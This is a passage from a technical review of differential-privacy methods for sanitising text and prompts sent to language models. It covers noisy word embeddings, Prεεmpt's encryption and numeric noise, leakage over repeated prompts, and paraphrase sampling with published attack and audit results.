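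Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, asked chatbots to undo the noise. They ran 284 Wikipedia passages through the mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues, using 50-dimensional vectors, and asked each model to recover the original from the noisy version. At ε = 12, the attack succeeded on 72% of the passages with LLaMA-2, 91% with GPT-4o and 94% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

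Pang and colleagues counted a success if the model recovered at least one name, date, place or similar item that the mechanism had removed, so 94% is not the share of items recovered. They also chose passages that were probably in the models' training data. One described the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. At ε = 8 the mechanism had turned "59th" into "31st" and Copenhagen into Lewisham, but had left "eurovision song" and "2014" in place, and with those two clues several models restored both facts. Claude 3 Opus also added the dates of the semi-finals and the names of the presenters, which were not in the original passage, so it was recalling the event from its training data. The attack is a threat to text that was once public and that somebody now wants to hide, which is the case Pang and colleagues had in mind. The results are weaker evidence of a threat to a private letter, which no model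 has been trained on. At the smallest ε they tried, the attack had no significant effect.

### Why these attacks don't break the theorem

The theorem limits what the output can reveal, but the limit is very loose at large ε. At ε = 4, CusText can be up to e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely to produce the observed word from one candidate original as from another. If a word has 20 equally likely originals, the best guess could then be right up to 74% of the time, so recovering half the words is consistent with the guarantee.

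The ceiling is higher still for the Laplace mechanism, because the exponent includes the distance. In the 50-dimensional GloVe table trained on Wikipedia, a word and its nearest neighbour are about 2.7 apart on average. At ε = 12, the permitted ratio at that distance is around 190 trillion, so the theorem offers no practical protection even between a word and its nearest neighbour. At ε = 1, the ratio is about 15, which still allows an attacker choosing between two equally likely words to be right 94% of the time. Real attacks at ε = 1 do far worse, because the noise is so large that the noisy vector carries little information about the original, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this extra protection.

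Context doesn't break the guarantee either. A note that mentions depression is likely to mention therapy and medication too. A plausible alternative note about a broken leg would differ in all of those words, and the distance between the two notes is the sum of all the differences. The theorem's ceiling rises with that distance, so it already allows for an attacker who combines the clues, as a good language model does. The theorem also doesn't limit what the attacker knew beforehand, such as where Eurovision took place in 2014. An attack would contradict the theorem only if it exceeded the ceiling, and that would point to a mistake in the proof or the code.

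### When reconstruction protects the author

Meisenbacher and colleagues found that language models sometimes make sanitised text more private, although they had expected the opposite. They gave each model three pairs of sanitised and original texts as examples, asked it to restore the rest, and then tested how well an attacker could identify who wrote the restored texts. On the Yelp reviews at ε = 1, restoration by GPT-4o mini cut the adaptive attacker's success from 73.5% to 25.6%. Always guessing the most prolific of the ten authors would have scored about 17%. On emails from the energy company Enron at ε = 10, the same model raised a static attacker's success from 11.9% to 23.1%.

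One of the emails, about plans for a weekend in Bolinas with Karen, David and Nina, suggests what happens. At ε = 1, so little of it survived that the model made up a new text, which kept Bolinas and a birthday but added Collingwood fans and a prosciutto party. The model's own prose replaced any traces of the author's style that the noise had left. At ε = 20, the names survived, and the model wrote a believable email around them.

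The post-processing rule reconciles the two results. Restoring a text uses only the sanitised version, so it can't add information about the original beyond what the model already contained. The best possible attacker therefore gains nothing when someone else restores the text first. A static attacker is far from the best possible. It was trained on clean text and performs badly on noisy text, so it benefits when restoration returns the emails to a form it can process. The fall in the adaptive attacker's success on Yelp is a real benefit only if no outsider ever sees the sanitised reviews, because an attacker who obtains them returns to a success rate of 73.5%.

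Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a fairly low ε, restoring the text before release, and publishing only the restored version. For a prompt, the restoring model has to run on the user's own device or another machine the user trusts. The restored text is more fluent, and its word count no longer matches the original's. It can also be less useful. When posts from a mental-health forum were sanitised at ε = 20, a classifier identified the condition correctly for 68.5% of them before GPT-4o mini restored them and 56.8% afterwards.

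## Adding noise to the numbers in a prompt

Numbers avoid the main problem with word embeddings. The distance between two ages is the difference between them, and the nearest neighbours of 50 are 49 and 51. Noise along a single line also tends to land on near neighbours, as Asghar and colleagues found when they compared it with noise in word vectors. Prεεmpt ("preempt"; Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of this. It is a program that cleans prompts on the user's own device, designed for people and companies who want a chatbot's help without giving the provider their names, account numbers, ages or salaries.

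### Encryption for names, noise for amounts

Prεεmpt first runs a named-entity recogniser, a model that finds items such as names, ages and sums of money in a text and labels each by type. The program then treats each item in one of two ways.

For names, credit card numbers and social security numbers, the chatbot's answer depends only on the format. For example, it can translate a letter to Marcus Chen as easily as one to Kaiser Soze. Prεεmpt encrypts these items with format-preserving encryption, which turns a valid item into another valid item of the same type. The social security number 055-46-6168 could become 569-83-4469. The user keeps the secret key, and the program decrypts any of these items that appear in the answer. Preserving the format seems to matter. GPT-4 correctly answered all 31 questions about facts in a document with format-preserving encryption, 77% when random strings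 of the wrong format replaced the items, and 71% with ordinary encryption.

For ages, salaries and bank balances, the answer depends on the value, so Prεεmpt replaces the number with a nearby one and relies on metric DP for the privacy guarantee. Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2026) give an example in their conference slides. Kaiser Soze, who is 50 and earns $500,000 a year, asks about retirement, but the provider sees a question from Marcus Chen, who is 48 and earns $485,000. Prεεmpt restores the name in the reply but not the age or salary, because no key can undo the noise.

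Users have to pick the right treatment for the task. An example on the *preempt* program's PyPI page encrypts sums of money, which changes a $200 bank withdrawal to $769,451,698. This does no harm in a translation, since the program can decrypt the sum afterwards, but it would ruin a request for financial advice.

### An age and a salary

Suppose the true number is x and the permitted outputs are the whole numbers from 1 to k. Prεεmpt outputs i with probability

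p(i | x) = e^(−ε|x − i|/2) / Σ e^(−ε|x − j|/2),

where the sum runs over all permitted outputs j. This is the exponential mechanism with the difference between two numbers as the distance, so it satisfies metric DP as long as the list of permitted outputs doesn't depend on x.

In their translation tests, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used ε = 1 per year and allowed ages from 10 to 99. A true age of 50 stays at 50 in about 24% of draws, lands within two years in 72%, and lands within five years in 94%. The guarantee allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of up to e between true ages of 50 and 51. In the middle of the range the actual factor is only about 1.65, because the denominators for the two ages are almost equal. An attacker choosing between 50 and 51 will be right 62% of the time, and one choosing between 50 and 60 will be right 96% of the time. The noise hides the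 exact age but not the decade. This is roughly what Roy Chowdhury and colleagues intended, because they consider exact age more sensitive than whether someone is young or middle-aged.

Salaries need a much smaller ε. At ε = 1 per dollar, the noise would move a salary by about two dollars on average, too little to hide it. In the conference version of the paper, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2026) advise users to decide how large a difference to hide and divide the overall ε by that amount. To hide differences of up to $20,000 at an overall ε of 1, the program would use 0.00005 per dollar. If the permitted range is wide enough, the average displacement is then about $40,000, which is half of an $80,000 salary. A displacement of $15,000, as in the slides, would be typical at about 0.00013 per dollar. At that setting, the permitted ratio reaches e for salaries only $7,500 apart.

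The numbers in a prompt share one privacy budget. Prεεmpt gives each of t numbers a parameter of ε/t, so the total loss between two prompts is at most ε times the largest single difference between them. Each number gets noisier as t grows. The user can reduce the noise by telling the program how the numbers are related. For example, a prompt might give a monthly salary of $5,000, a yearly salary of $60,000, deductions of $10,000 and a taxable income of $50,000. Only two of these are independent. The program adds noise to the monthly salary and the deductions, with ε/2 each, and might get $5,200 and $9,800. It then calculates a yearly salary of $62,400 and a taxable income of $52,600 from the noisy figures. This calculation is post-processing, so it uses no more of the budget, and the four numbers are still consistent.

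### What the guarantee concedes

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy through a game. An attacker picks two prompts, the program cleans one at random, and the attacker guesses which one it was. A leakage function describes what cleaning leaves visible, and its result, the leakage, must be the same for both prompts. Even if the program deleted the sensitive items, the leakage of "My age is 26" would be "My age is [ ]". The leakage therefore includes all the surrounding words and the number and types of the sensitive items.

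The guarantee doesn't cover what the rest of the prompt reveals. "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage" contains no name or number to change, so the provider receives it word for word. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this example and leave such cases to future work. The encryption also gives a name the same substitute whenever the key is the same, so the provider can tell that two prompts concern one person without knowing who it is.

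The recogniser can also miss an item, which then stays in the prompt unchanged. In a comparison on 600 translation samples, it found 97% of the personal items. The conference version adds the missed items to the leakage, which keeps the theorem correct but doesn't protect a person whose salary the recogniser missed.

The main theorem bounds the attacker's advantage, defined as twice the probability of winning minus 1, by e^(lε) plus a negligible term for the encryption, where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two prompts. But an advantage can never exceed 1, and e^(lε) is never less than 1, so this bound doesn't limit the attacker at all. The mistake doesn't affect the sampling rule, and the metric DP inequality gives a better bound of (e^(lε) − 1)/(e^(lε) + 1). At lε = 1 this is 0.46, which means the attacker guesses correctly at most 73% of the time.

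### How useful the noisy prompts are

Several of the utility results are weak evidence about metric DP, because the tests mostly used encryption. In the translation tests, the program encrypted names and amounts of money and added noise only to ages. Translation quality hardly changed, but a translator rarely needs to know anyone's exact age. A test on long summaries of books and films involved only names. With noise at ε = 1, GPT-4o answered all 20 questions about which of two credit cards had the higher balance, but the answer to such a question changes only if the noise reverses the order of the balances.

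The most informative test used ConvFinQA, a set of financial reports with chains of questions that require calculation. Prεεmpt added noise to every number except the years. The median relative error of GPT-4o's answers was 40% at ε = 0.1, 7.8% at ε = 0.5, 4.1% at ε = 1 and 2.4% at ε = 2, compared with zero on the original reports. An error of a few per cent may be fine for a savings plan, but not for a tax return. A quarter of the answers at ε = 1 were off by 99% or more. However, the model also made very large errors on the original reports, partly because some questions left the answer's sign or scale unclear.

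These experiments measured usefulness. The case for privacy relied on the theorem, which covers one session at a time. The user sets ε as a budget for each session, and the program is designed to store nothing afterwards, so a firm that asks about the same price every week gets new noise each time.

### Sixteen questions about the same figures

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured what a provider could learn from such a history. Small firms often ask chatbots about prices and costs, and the resulting profit margins can be trade secrets. Nobody could check an attacker's guesses against real margins, which aren't public, so the researchers generated 300 artificial firms in six sectors, from bakeries to machine shops, and based the typical margins on US tax statistics and industry tables.

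The attacker is an "honest-but-curious" provider, which runs the service properly but tries to learn from the prompts. It knows how the disguise works and has statistics on prices, costs and margins for each type of product. It can also tell which prompts come from the same firm and which figure belongs to which product. A margin counts as recovered if the attacker's guess is within 5 percentage points of the true value, and a unit cost if it is within 10%.

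Li and colleagues tested the money function in the code that Prεεmpt's developers released in April 2025. The table shows the recovery rates from one prompt and how many percentage points they rise when the provider sees 16 prompts about the same figures. The increases come from a subset of 60 firms, with one product each.

| | Margins, one prompt | Unit costs, one prompt | Margins, increase over 16 prompts | Unit costs, increase over 16 prompts |
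|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector statistics only | 28.1% | 16.0% | | |
| ε = 0.5 | 27.5% | 26.1% | +8.3 | +14.4 |
| ε = 1 | 29.5% | 31.5% | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| ε = 2 | 32.5% | 38.2% | +32.2 | +23.9 |

The provider learns something about costs from a single prompt, but almost nothing about margins beyond what it could guess from the sector. After 16 prompts at ε = 2, it recovers 51.1% of the margins, up from 18.9% for the same firms after one prompt.

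The margin result at ε = 0.5 is the weakest. The increase was 6.1 points across all 250 test firms, but on 60 newly generated firms it was 4.4 points and not statistically significant. It also lost significance when prices and costs drifted by 1% between prompts. The increases at ε = 1 and ε = 2 remained statistically significant on the new firms, with drift of up to 5%, and against attackers with less accurate sector statistics. All the firms are artificial, and a real provider might have better or worse background information. Having a language model read the prose as well added at most 2.5 points, but the generated prompts contained few useful clues.

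### Fresh noise adds up

This growth is expected from the composition rule. Sixteen independent releases at ε = 0.5 have a combined parameter of 8 per unit of distance. For two prices one unit apart, the permitted probability ratio rises from 1.65 to nearly 3,000. At ε = 2, the combined parameter is 32. In effect, the provider averages repeated measurements, and averaging 16 independent readings reduces the typical error to a quarter of that of a single reading.

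The effect of a given ε also depends on the unit of distance. The released function divides its output range into 100 steps and measures ε per step. For prices from $2 to $99, one step is about $10, more than twice the price of a pastry. At ε = 1, the noise changed a typical bakery price by 83% and a typical construction price by 10%. Across all 250 test firms, 16 prompts at ε = 2 raised margin recovery by 38.1 points for construction subcontractors and by a statistically insignificant 3.3 points for bakeries.

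### A range chosen from the private value

The released function also has a flaw that appears in a single prompt. It chooses the range of possible outputs by looking at the private number:

| True value, in whole dollars | Output range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 to 99 | 2 to 1,000 |
| 100 to 999 | 100 to 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 to 10,000 |

An output of 2 is possible when the true value is 99 but not when it is 100, so no finite ε can hold between the two values, although they are only a dollar apart. The metric DP inequality holds only between values that share a range. No finite ε can hold between texts of different lengths under the word mechanism either, for the same reason.

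In one of the test prompts, a clothing firm sells a jacket for $104.03 that costs it $90.01. At ε = 1, the function changed these figures to $298 and $81, which raises the apparent margin from 13% to 73%. Anyone who knows the code can still tell that the price has three digits before the decimal point and the cost at most two, because only the range for values from 100 to 999 has a step at 298, and only the range for values from 2 to 99 has one at 81. The provider can't always identify the range, because some outputs occur in more than one.

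To separate this flaw from the accumulation of noise, Li and colleagues set ε to one millionth, which makes the output depend almost entirely on the range. From one prompt, the provider still recovered 4.8 percentage points more of the unit costs than it could from sector statistics. At ε = 0.5 the advantage was 10.1 points, so the range may account for a good part of that advantage. Over 16 prompts with ε at one millionth, recovery rose by only 0.6 points for margins and 1.7 for unit costs. Most of the leak from the range therefore occurs with the first prompt, and the growth in recovery over a history comes from the fresh noise.

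The sampling rule in the original paper takes a list of permitted outputs as given, and its proof is sound if that list doesn't depend on the private number. The conference version lets the program compute the range from "some user-provided information", which is safe only if that information doesn't depend on the private number.

A fixed range removes the flaw but doesn't guarantee strong protection. Li and colleagues also built a variant with a fixed range of $0 to $50,000, measuring distance in dollars and dividing ε among the numbers in the prompt. Its guarantee covers every pair of prices in the range, yet one prompt was enough to recover 45% of margins at ε = 0.5 and 59% at ε = 2. An ε of 0.5 per dollar gives much weaker protection than 0.5 per ten-dollar step. Measuring distance between the logarithms of prices would make the noise proportional to the price while keeping the range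 fixed.

### Reusing one noisy value

Li and colleagues suggest that the program should fix the range in advance, draw one noisy value for each figure, store it and send the same value every time. If it sends the same noisy price 16 times, the privacy parameter stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 8, because copying a noisy value is post-processing. RAPPOR, a 2014 system for collecting statistics from users' devices, stores its randomised answers for the same reason. Prεεmpt can already do this within a prompt. If someone gives their age twice and their year of birth once, it can add noise to the age once and calculate the other two values from the noisy age.

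Nobody has yet tested this remedy on Prεεmpt. The experimental evidence comes from other ways of disguising numbers, mainly an order-preserving substitution, which replaces numbers using a secret increasing function. This method has no metric DP guarantee. Li and colleagues based their version on a published description, filled in the missing details, and divided the number line into fixed public intervals. When each prompt used a fresh function, their standard attacker recovered 25.0% of margins after one prompt and 59.4% after 16.

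A fair comparison of fresh and reused functions requires an attacker that can use all the products shown in a prompt. With fresh functions, this attacker's recovery rate rose from 23.9% to 53.9%, but with one reused function it rose only to 24.4%. The recovery rate of a more exact attack on the reused function rose from 24.4% to 30.0%, an increase that could be due to chance.

They also explained the difference by proving that if every prompt uses the same secret and the figures don't change, all the prompts together reveal no more than one full-precision view of all the disguised figures. That view may already reveal too much. For example, multiplying every amount by the same secret number leaves profit margins unchanged, so the first prompt exposes them and reusing the secret can't prevent this. Fresh secrets are harmless if each disguised prompt depends only on information such as the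 numbers' order, because a hundred prompts then reveal only that order. The tested substitution leaks more with fresh secrets because its intervals are public and each new function gives another rough estimate of where a number lies.

Reuse requires the program to recognise a figure it has seen before, which normally means keeping a table on the device. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed Prεεmpt to avoid keeping one, arguing that stored secrets create a privacy risk and conflict with European and Californian data protection law, including the right to have data deleted. However, the released package already stores a mapping between original and disguised values and can use it for decryption. The program could instead generate the noise from the secret key and the true value, so that the same value always gets the same noise without a table.

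Reuse also makes a bad draw permanent. If the jacket's price comes out as $298, every later answer will be based on that price, so asking again won't help. A distinctive noisy number could also let the provider recognise the same firm under a different account.

Changing figures are harder to handle. If the jacket's price rises to $110, the program can keep sending the old noisy value, but the advice will gradually become out of date. It can instead draw a new value, but the provider then learns that the price has changed and gets a second independent reading of nearly the same number. Weekly price changes would bring back most of the original problem. The proof of the ceiling assumes fixed figures, and Li and colleagues did not test reuse with changing ones.

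## Rewriting a text by sampling from a language model

Prεεmpt leaves the writer's style intact, and the noisy-word mechanism keeps the number and order of the words. Mattern and colleagues proposed paraphrasing the whole text with a language model, which can change all three. A program on the user's device has the model paraphrase the private text and sends only the paraphrase. A language model already picks its words at random, and Mattern and colleagues showed that this randomness can satisfy differential privacy without added noise.

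### Temperature sampling as a privacy mechanism

Suppose the model has the private text x in its prompt and has written part of the paraphrase. It gives each possible next token v a logit z(v | x) and picks v with probability p(v | x), which is exp(z(v | x)/T) divided by the sum of such terms over the vocabulary. A privacy bound requires a limit on how much a logit can change when the private text changes, and *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) points out that raw logits have no such limit. The program therefore clips them, raising any logit below a fixed minimum to that minimum and lowering any logit above a fixed maximum to that maximum. Let C be the difference between the maximum and the minimum.

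Now replace x with any other text x′, and keep the part of the paraphrase already written. The logit of v changes by at most C, so its term changes by a factor of at most e^(C/T). The same limit applies to every other term, so the sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(C/T). Together these give

p(v | x) ≤ e^(2C/T) · p(v | x′).

Sampling this way is the exponential mechanism with the logit as the score, and its privacy parameter is ε = 2C/T per token. Each new token depends on the private text and on earlier tokens, which are already part of the output, so the privacy losses add up to a total ε of 2nC/T for a paraphrase of n tokens.

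The derivation holds for any two texts x and x′. Two complaints that differ in one word get the same bound as a complaint and a recipe, so the guarantee is local DP and doesn't depend on the distance between the texts. A distance-based version would need a limit on how fast the logits change as the text changes.

Two common shortcuts break the guarantee. The first is top-k sampling, in which the model considers only the k highest-scoring tokens. A token can be on that list for one private text and off it for another, which makes the ratio of its probabilities under the two texts infinite. The second is using a clipping range that depends on the private text. Mattern and colleagues rescaled the logits using the minimum and maximum logit. Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024), in *DP-MLM*, switched to a fixed range because those two values reveal something about the text.

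### How large the total becomes

In *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024) measured the logits of FLAN-T5-base, a small open model from Google, and clipped them to between −19.23 and 7.48. The lower bound is the average logit and the upper bound is four standard deviations above it, so the width C is 26.71. At temperature 1, ε is 53.4 per token and 5,342 for a 100-token paraphrase. The permitted probability ratio is about 10²³ for one token and has more than 2,300 digits for the whole paraphrase.

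The formula overstates the loss somewhat. In the worst case, one token has the highest permitted logit for x and the lowest for x′, while every other token has the lowest for x and the highest for x′. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the exact worst-case ε is 37 per token, which still adds up to 3,700 over 100 tokens.

A higher temperature lowers ε, but the text soon falls apart. A total of 10 over 100 tokens requires a temperature of 534, at which the model's favourite token is only 5% more likely than its least favourite. More generally, if the vocabulary has V tokens, clipped sampling keeps every token's probability between

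e^(−ε/2)/V and e^(ε/2)/V.

With V = 32,000 and ε = 10, the upper limit is 0.46%, so even where only one word would make sense, the model picks it less than once in 200 draws. The limit doesn't reach 100% until ε is about 21. Ordinary prose has many places where few words fit, so a readable paraphrase of 100 tokens needs a total ε in or close to the thousands. Changing the clipping range doesn't help, because the limit depends only on ε and V. One way around the limit is to clip only the difference between the model's logits and a public model's. In *InvisibleInk* (2025), that difference varied about ten times less than the logits themselves.

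The limit also casts doubt on some published values of ε. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) describes clipping the logits of a larger FLAN-T5 model to between −95 and 8, rescaling them to between 0 and 1, and sampling at temperatures from 1.25 to 1.75. The paper reports an ε of 1.14 to 1.6 per token. At 1.6, no token could be more than 2.2 times as likely as any other, and the output would be close to a random list of tokens. Yet a classifier trained on news articles rewritten this way sorted them into four topics with a score of 92.6, compared with 94.5 for the originals. This score would be plausible if the program had sampled from the clipped logits without rescaling them, in which case ε would be between 118 and 165 per token.

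### DP-Prompt

Mattern and colleagues had trained a small model, GPT-2, to paraphrase. In *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) instead asked an existing model for a paraphrase, with no special training. They called the method DP-Prompt and tested it on about 15,000 IMDb film reviews and 17,000 Yelp reviews, each set written by ten authors.

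The best results came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) at temperature 1.5. A classifier could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones as well after paraphrasing as before. On the original reviews, an attacker who read the full text identified authors with a score of 0.99 on IMDb and 0.97 on Yelp. Paraphrasing cut the static attacker's score by 54% on IMDb and 73% on Yelp. It cut the score of the adaptive attacker, who had trained on paraphrases, by only 10% and 24%, to about 0.89 and 0.73.

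We can learn little about differential privacy from these results. ChatGPT didn't expose its logits, so Utpala and colleagues couldn't clip them. They argue that a guarantee still holds because a computer can store only logits of limited size, but without a known limit nobody can calculate ε. They also sent the full reviews to OpenAI. They acknowledge that this defeats the purpose of local DP, and they included ChatGPT to show what a strong model could do.

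When open models ran on the user's own machine, protecting privacy reduced the text's usefulness much more. The next table shows results for a FLAN-T5 model with 3 billion parameters and clipped logits, on the IMDb reviews. The attack is adaptive and uses sentence embeddings. It is a weaker attack, which scored 0.93 on the original reviews. Random guessing would score about 0.1 for the author and 0.5 for the opinion.

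| Temperature | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author identified | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Favourable or not | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Rewriting that nearly hides the author also nearly hides the reviewer's opinion. Removing the clipping raised each of these scores by no more than 0.04. Top-k sampling with k = 40 at temperature 1.5 gave 0.31 for the author and 0.67 for the opinion. Unclipped sampling from the full vocabulary at temperature 1.0 gave almost the same scores, 0.28 and 0.67.

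A paraphrase can also hide a writer's style but keep the facts. One Yelp reviewer mentioned an $8 cocktail, a $3.25 club soda, tuna with portabello "fries" and a lack of phone reception. ChatGPT's paraphrase kept all four, so anyone who had been at the table could recognise the review. Utpala and colleagues warn that postcodes and bank details can also survive paraphrasing, especially in emails and messages.

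### DP-MLM

DP-MLM replaces one word at a time, using a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The program gives the model, RoBERTa-base, the original sentence followed by a copy with one word hidden. It clips the logits for the hidden word, samples a replacement and puts it into the copy before moving on to the next word. In an example from the paper, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow". When the model isn't given the original sentence as well, the rewrite mentions a boy and a bench instead.

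Meisenbacher and colleagues compared DP-MLM with DP-Prompt running on FLAN-T5-base. The author scores below are for an adaptive attacker on 2,500 Yelp reviews by ten authors, and the opinion scores are for single sentences from film reviews. The Yelp reviews are a poor test of opinion because labelling them all favourable scores 96.35, and neither method beat that by more than 0.3.

| | Original | ε = 10 | ε = 25 | ε = 50 | ε = 100 | ε = 250 |
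|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, DP-MLM | 87.2 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 73.9 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| Author, DP-Prompt | 87.2 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 24.5 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Favourable or not, DP-MLM | 95.7 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| Favourable or not, DP-Prompt | 95.7 | 50.9 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 83.7 | 85.2 |

DP-MLM keeps more of the meaning at small ε, but hides the author much less well. Its score of 62.4 at ε = 10 is surprising, because at that setting no replacement can have a probability above about 0.3% and most are close to random. The likely explanation is that DP-MLM doesn't replace stop words, such as "the", "there" and "of". How often someone uses these words is a familiar clue to authorship, and the attacker sees them unchanged. The stated ε doesn't cover stop words. If one text has "the" where another has "cat", an output with any other word in that position rules out the first text,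 so no finite ε holds between the two. The proof also compares only texts of equal length, as does the proof for the noisy-word mechanism.

Given the sentence "Emma and Harriet were attacked yesterday", DP-Prompt produced gibberish at ε = 10 and 25, and returned the sentence word for word at ε = 50, 100 and 250. At ε = 250, DP-MLM changed the sentence to say that Pat and Harriet had been kidnapped.

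### Removing the guarantee

If clipping has so little effect on the attacks, the protection may not come from differential privacy. Meisenbacher and Matthes tested this in 2024 by rewriting blog posts with FLAN-T5-base in three ways. The first was DP-Prompt with clipped logits and an ε between 25 and 250 per token. The second used the same temperatures without clipping, so it had no known ε. The third used plain top-k sampling, which has no finite ε.

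The table compares the first two. Similarity is the average closeness of the embeddings of the original and rewritten posts, where 1 means identical. The author score measures how well an adaptive attacker picks a post's author from ten bloggers. On the original posts, the attacker scored 66.5.

| ε per token | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2.14 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
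| Similarity, clipped | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Similarity, unclipped | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Author, clipped | 2.7 | 33.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
| Author, unclipped | 2.7 | 33.3 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 57.3 |

From ε = 50 upwards, sampling with and without clipping gives almost the same results. At these temperatures, tokens with below-average logits are almost never selected, so raising their logits to the average changes very little. Top-k sampling gave a similar trade-off. With k = 50, similarity was 0.71 and the author score was 42.6. With k = 3, they were 0.79 and 49.9. Linear interpolation between the clipped results at ε = 50 and ε = 100 gives author scores of about 44 and 51 at those similarities. In this range, an attacker's success depends on how far the paraphrase departs from the original, and very little on whether the sampling method has a proven privacy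 guarantee.

Meisenbacher and Matthes see a benefit from clipping at ε = 25, where the clipped text was closer to the original and the author score was equally low. This result is hard to explain, because clipping can only narrow the gaps between logits, so at the same temperature it should make the output more random. The clipped text at ε = 25 also shared more exact phrases with the original than the text at ε = 50 did, although it should have been noisier. In any case, the text was barely readable. The comparison covers one small model and one collection of blogs, but Utpala and colleagues' FLAN-T5 results on film reviews show the same pattern.

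### Dividing the budget and rewriting in groups

All these methods give every token the same ε. In *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025) fixed a total ε for the whole document and divided it unevenly among the words. Their program scores each word in five ways, including how rare it is, whether it is part of a name, and how much the meaning of the text changes without it. It then averages the scores and gives the most sensitive words the smallest share of ε, and therefore the most noise.

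They tested the uneven split on 1-Diffractor and on DP-BART, which adds noise to a vector representing a whole passage, but not on sampling. Compared with an even split, it lowered the static attacker's success in 15 of 18 tests and the adaptive attacker's in 13 of 18, but nearly always made the text less useful. With DP-BART at a total ε of 1,000, the adaptive attacker's score on Yelp authors fell from 61.2 to 37.3. But at the same total, a classifier's score for recognising the topics of rewritten BBC articles fell from 90.5 to 33.9.

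The program calculates the shares from the private text, which complicates the guarantee. If two notes have the same word in the same place but different surrounding words, 1-Diffractor will add different amounts of noise to that word. Metric DP requires identical treatment when the distance is zero, and adding up the shares doesn't account for the difference in noise. Clipped sampling would work better here. A token with share ε has a probability between e^(−ε/2)/V and e^(ε/2)/V, so if its share is ε₁ in one text and ε₂ in another, its probability can differ by a factor of at most e^((ε₁+ε₂)/2). If both texts have the same total and the same number of output tokens, these exponents add up to no more than the total.

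Rewriting the same text several times weakens the formal privacy guarantee. In *DP-GTR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a program makes several paraphrases of a prompt and counts which words recur. A word that recurs despite random rewriting is probably either essential to the meaning or identifying, like a name. The program then gives a language model the most fluent paraphrase as an example and asks for a new version that avoids the recurring words. Li and colleagues report that this balances privacy and usefulness better than earlier methods on two question-answering tasks.

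With m paraphrases of n tokens each, the total is mnε. For ten paraphrases of 100 tokens at 53.4 per token, that is 53,420. Li and colleagues say that the later steps reduce real exposure without lowering this figure. The list of words to avoid is also post-processing, so the formal guarantee would still hold if the program sent that list to the provider, even though it may contain names the user wants to hide.

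### What an ε in the tens or hundreds guarantees

The guarantee gives almost no protection against an attacker choosing between two candidate texts. At ε = 25, a single token could allow a correct guess in all but one of 72 billion cases. A total of 5,342 for a document is also weak, because a program that almost never changes the text can have a much smaller ε. One such program returns a 100-token text unchanged 999,999 times in a million, and otherwise returns 100 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. Any output is possible from any input, so the program satisfies local DP for texts of that length, with an ε of 100·ln 32,000 + ln 1,000,000, or about 1,051.

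Researchers who defend these methods reply that the bound describes the worst case and that actual losses may be much smaller. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and audits six rewriting methods to estimate their actual losses. In each trial, an attacker sees a rewritten text and two candidate originals and has to pick the right one. After 10,000 trials, the audit converts a cautious estimate p of the attacker's success rate into an observed ε of ln(p/(1 − p)). An estimate of 90% gives 2.2, and a perfect score gives 7.54, the highest value that 10,000 trials can support.

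Methods with the same stated ε had very different observed values. The observed ε of DP-BART and an older method of the same kind stayed close to zero even at a stated ε of 1,000 for the whole sentence, while DP-Prompt and DP-MLM, whose stated ε is per token, were much easier to attack. Part of the difference is due to the units, but a low observed ε can also mean that the output has little to do with the input. A reconstruction of Mattern and colleagues' paraphraser had nearly the same observed ε at every setting. Given a garbled request to play an album, it wrote "The people are rainbow colored". The underlying model had learned to write captions in a certain style and gave the words of the request almost no probability.

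DP-Prompt, by contrast, shows that the worst case can happen in practice. At stated ε values of 250 and 1,000, it returned a review of a heating-oil supplier word for word. In another review, the writer begged the reader, in capitals, not to share the writer's name or email address. At 1,000, DP-Prompt changed only the capitalization of that review. At ε = 10, it turned both reviews into strings of unrelated words.

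An audit can also show only that ε is at least a certain size, because a stronger attack might reveal more. Li and colleagues asked a language model which candidate looked right, or compared embeddings. Anyone with a copy of the rewriting model can instead calculate how likely it was to produce the observed paraphrase from each candidate, and pick the candidate with the higher likelihood. By Bayes' rule, no other method does better when the two candidates are equally likely beforehand. The figures from Li and colleagues are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they don't put an upper limit on what a determined attacker could learn.

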